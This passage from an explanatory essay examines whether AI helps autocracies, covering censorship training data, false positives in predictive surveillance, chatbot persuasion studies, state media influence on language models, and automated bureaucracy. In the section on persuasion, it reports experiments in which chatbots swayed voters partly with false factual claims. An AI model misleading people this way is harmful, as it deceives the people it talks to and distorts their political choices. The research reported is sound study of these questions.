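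Language models could also become what the paper calls "ideological oracles." A model could explain in detail how Beijing's "dual circulation" economic strategy applies to ball-bearing factories, even if no leader had ever written about ball bearings. This could help a huge bureaucracy act together, but it could also hide whatever the ideology leaves out. The Chinese company DeepSeek already trains its models to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and officials who depended on such models might overlook problems that don't fit the party's account of itself.

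It isn't clear how well such an oracle would work. Two officials might get opposite answers because they worded their questions differently, or because one knew how to get the answer he wanted. If engineers made the answers perfectly consistent, local officials would have less freedom to adapt orders to conditions that leaders in the capital know nothing about.

Democracies may have the same problems. A senior Pentagon official wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defense strategy. Americans outside the Pentagon can at least criticize the results in public.

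Farrell has grown more cautious about how AI will affect authoritarianism. In *AI as Governance*, he wrote that AI may help autocrats search huge amounts of data but may also make them less able to see what matters to their survival. He added that the subject deserved far more research than it had received. A year later, Farrell and Shalizi wrote that no one really knows whether powerful AI will make societies much more vulnerable to authoritarianism. They offered only a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies with language models will be harder to control than critics fear and supporters hope, partly because nobody can tell exactly what information the models discard.

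None of the later work Wallace lists on his website is about AI, so the ideas in the 2025 and 2026 papers are Farrell and Shalizi's. His last public comment on whether AI favors tyranny seems to be his December 2022 interview with The China Project.

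## What later research shows on the points in dispute

### Training a censor on silence

The study that Farrell welcomed in 2023 was about censorship software, which learns to recognize forbidden posts from examples. In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, Yang (2023) argued that repression makes those examples scarce, because people who fear punishment keep their most dangerous opinions to themselves. A later version of the paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this shortage of useful training data the "authoritarian data problem".

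This is hard to test because nobody can collect the posts that people decided not to write. Cory Doctorow's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* (2023) describes Yang's solution. Yang took ten million Chinese social media posts from the start of the pandemic, before companies had to censor certain posts about it, and treated them as what people say when they speak freely. He also obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to judge whether posts were politically sensitive. Using that model's judgments as the correct answers, he could simulate different amounts of self-censorship and test how well an AI trained under each could do the censor's job.

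The AI became less accurate as repression increased, and it did worst in a simulated crisis, when people stopped hiding what they thought. If people grumble online about food prices but never write that Xi Jinping should resign, software trained on their posts will learn to recognize complaints about food. If a lockdown then makes thousands of people angry enough to call for his resignation, the software will have been trained on no examples of that demand when the government most needs to suppress it.

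Farrell reported that more data of the same kind barely helped. If nobody dares to call for Xi's resignation, ten million posts contain no more calls for it than one million do.

Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts that Chinese users had written on Twitter, where they had less reason to censor themselves, but it stayed well below that of a model trained on uncensored posts. An open internet abroad can therefore make domestic censorship more effective. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, describe an exchange in which autocracies get valuable data from democracies, while AI developers in democracies take in text shaped by censorship and propaganda.

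Yang's experiment is better evidence than anything in the 2022 essay, but it has limits. The experiment's correct answers came from a censor, so "accuracy" means agreeing with the company about what to block, which is easier than knowing what the public believes. The early pandemic posts were not entirely free either, because Wuhan authorities had already punished Li Wenliang for his warning.

Language models may also have weakened the result. A model trained on uncensored text from all over the world doesn't need a Chinese example to recognize a demand for a leader's resignation. The Twitter test is consistent with this. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, still held that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough. One reason is that Chinese text comes overwhelmingly from places Beijing controls. Baidu Baike, the government-backed online encyclopedia,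 has over 27 million entries, while the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, had trained language software on each encyclopedia and found that the two versions associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action.

Foreign data is also of limited use because people in China write differently. They use puns, homophones and cultural references to get past the filters, which Chinese speakers abroad have less need to do. The Hong Kong activist and former legislator Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, writes that companies therefore still use human reviewers to decide ambiguous cases after AI makes a first pass. He advises Chinese dissidents on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that they don't give the censors examples of coded language.

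Law also gives an example of how well the combination can work. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese social media users began talking about it at once, but the censors needed only a short time to catch up with the new subject and suppress the discussion. One WeChat user sent a colleague a private joke about immortality, and it never arrived.

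### Ten dissidents in a million

Censors look for forbidden posts, while the security police want to find dangerous people, ideally before they act. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, but doubt that it can search a whole population for opponents nobody has noticed yet.

Software that predicts who poses a threat gives each person a risk score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be before the police visit. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, which are real threats that the system misses. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma."

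They ask readers to imagine a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and software that is 99 percent accurate. If that means it is right about 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else, it will probably catch at least nine of the ten. It will also wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. In a country of 1.4 billion, the same software would wrongly flag about 14 million people.

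Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." The false alarms come from the 1 percent error rate as well as the rarity of dissidents, and better software could lower that rate. With a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent, the system would flag about ten innocent people in the million. Half of its alarms would then be real, and the police could easily investigate all twenty people flagged. In general, about half the alarms are real when the false-positive rate equals the share of threats in the population.

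The police could also run a second check on the first 10,000 names. If that check were also 99 percent accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only about 100 innocent people would remain on the list. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a person whose phone records look suspicious may look suspicious on camera for the same reason.

Better AI could help a great deal if it can reach such a low error rate. Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing about why that would be difficult. People change their behavior once they know what the system looks for. They wear masks, leave their phones at home and move from public posts to private chats, so last month's data becomes a poor guide. With only ten dissidents in a million people, there are few examples to learn from. A worker who joins a protest today because the factory stopped paying wages may have given no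 sign of it last week.

Their main real-world example is the health code, China's phone-based system during the pandemic. It gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a red code could keep someone at home. Some people went into quarantine because of errors, with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials reportedly turned codes red to stop depositors at rural banks in Henan from traveling to protest after a corruption scandal.

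The Henan case is a poor illustration of the calibration dilemma because officials deliberately made the software give a false result. A more accurate system would have been just as useful to them.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also connect the health codes to the protests of late 2022. In October, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which left censors no words to delete. On December 7 the government dropped most of its restrictions, while the police pursued some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for such swings, in which the government tightens control until people resist and then abruptly loosens it.

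But the protesters were angry about lockdowns, which confined whole neighborhoods whether or not software had flagged the people in them. A search for hidden dissidents would affect far fewer people. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford professor who studies political communication in China, made this point to the political scientist Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026). She said the 2022 backlash came because the lockdowns had disrupted daily life for a substantial share of the population. She is not sure there will be a backlash if surveillance hurts only a few people and most of the others notice less street crime.

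Pan also argues that Chinese officials will tolerate many false positives to avoid any false negatives. This fits the score sheets that Wallace collected, under which officials were punished for unrest. None of the targets he described concerned wrongful detention. Such an official may accept 10,000 false alarms to catch ten threats, unless the false alarms cause a scandal big enough to reach Beijing.

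Yang's co-author Margaret Roberts, of the University of California, San Diego, said in the same interview that more accurate surveillance might cause less backlash and so strengthen the system. If she is right, better AI would benefit the ruler by easing the calibration dilemma.

Even inaccurate surveillance can frighten people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff," after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. People censor themselves when they believe the cameras catch everything, which leaves the police with less to do but deepens the dictator's dilemma. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the fear to fade as people see the system fail.

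It may fade without bringing the government down. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women went on breaking it. AI did not prevent an uprising either. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of Iranians joined the largest protests since 1979, and the government survived because it still had forces, including foreign militias, willing to use live ammunition. The death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

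### Chatbots and political opinions

Farrell, Newman and Wallace dismissed mass mind control in 2022, pointing to the disappointing record of targeted advertising. Researchers have since tested chatbots, which can respond to a voter's arguments. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had measured for political advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

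These effects are substantial for one conversation, though far from mind control. Unlike the machines Harari had imagined, the chatbots persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of them false, and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques.

Pan doubts that such results will carry over to real life. People in an experiment give the chatbot their attention, but voters in an election would also hear from many other sources, and every party would use the same tools. Roberts is more worried about persuasion, but she told Truex that research on tailoring messages to individuals hasn't shown huge effects so far.

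Pan's doubt rests partly on competition, which an autocrat can restrict. China blocks ChatGPT and requires models on its domestic market to censor their answers. Roberts compares the result to the time when there were only a few television channels, and whoever controlled them controlled most of what people heard. Baidu and Weibo have built DeepSeek's model into their search services, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), so people who search for certain topics get the official account. This kind of censorship partly avoids Yang's data problem, because a company that controls the answer doesn't have to recognize every forbidden post.

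The censorship can be clumsy, though. Pan once asked DeepSeek about tickets for a section of the Great Wall, and the conversation vanished when the answer mentioned Mao Zedong. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the skill and equipment can download them and remove some of the political restrictions.

Governments can influence foreign chatbots too. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that state-controlled media affect the models' answers through their training data. In one test, which Fortune (2026) describes, they gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. Countries with less press freedom tended to get more favorable descriptions in their own main language than in English. Readers may not notice a state newspaper's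 influence on an American chatbot's answers, even if they would distrust the newspaper itself.

This shows that propaganda changes what chatbots write, but not that it changes what their users believe. Pan thinks people may respond to the flood of AI text by trusting everything less. A ruler might welcome a public that believes nothing his opponents say, but he would also find that public harder to persuade.

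### Machines in place of officials

Roberts gives the best short case that AI could free rulers from dishonest subordinates. Before AI, governments had to recruit, train and supervise large numbers of people with their own interests to watch everyone else. When she and Pan began studying Chinese censorship, human readers did most of it. Automating that reading removes motives such as protecting a relative or winning a promotion, so it may reduce the principal-agent problem.

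This applies best where the machine collects the information itself, as with Weber's cameras, and less well where officials supply the data or decide what to do with the results. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials may suppress alerts when Beijing wants stability and inflate them when it wants vigilance. The Henan officials intervened more directly, changing the depositors' status in the system without having to falsify a report to Beijing.

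AI also adds a new group of agents, the companies that build it. A vendor has good reason to exaggerate how reliable its product is, and a police chief who has spent heavily on it may not want to learn that it is less reliable than claimed. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required major platforms to register and assess algorithms that can influence public opinion, and to report changes to them. That gives Beijing some control, but much of it depends on what the companies disclose.

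It is also unclear whether AI has saved much labor overall. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer officers after buying AI, but Law says nobody knows whether AI has significantly reduced the total cost of keeping order. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on keeping order in 2019, more than its official military budget. Pan notes that the models that help a government sort through information also produce much more of it, and she doesn't know which effect will be larger.

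Roberts also sees a use for AI in Chinese civil society, which has lost most of its organizations over the past 15 or 20 years. A few people with AI could now do some of the work those organizations did, such as searching thousands of government documents for evidence of local corruption. If Beijing let them publish, it might learn something from them, as it did from the American embassy's air readings.

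### Specialists' views in 2026

Pan and Roberts both reject the idea that AI inherently favors either governments or citizens. Both recall that many people expected social media to spread democracy, and that governments learned to use it for repression. Pan stresses that China already had mass surveillance and detained people preventively without language models. Roberts is more alarmed about surveillance, especially attempts to stop dissidents before they act. She expects people to keep finding ways around it, but thinks AI offers no substitute for elections, the rule of law and the separation of powers.

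Researchers have better evidence on individual tools than on whether those tools keep governments in power. In *Information Control in Autocracies*, a review of the field, Talgatova (2026) concludes that scholars still lack a definitive understanding of the long-term effects on public opinion and political stability.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues take a firmer position in a June 2026 commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. They point out that recorded incidents of dissent in China have continued to rise despite its surveillance. This is weak evidence that the surveillance fails because, as they acknowledge, there might have been even more dissent without it. The findings of Beraja and colleagues suggest that there would have been more.

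Carrozza and colleagues are more worried about countries that are only now becoming autocratic. China spent decades building its network of police stations, neighborhood committees and informers before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy facial recognition and a command center as a package, and the commentary lists Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested buyers. Carrozza and colleagues judge that AI helps such governments more than it constrains them.

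If Minxin Pei is right that China's system depends on its informers, these buyers will get less control than they expect. They may also depend on their suppliers. Pan notes that Beijing could reserve its models for domestic use and that American companies could cut off access to theirs, although a government that had already downloaded an open model could keep running it.
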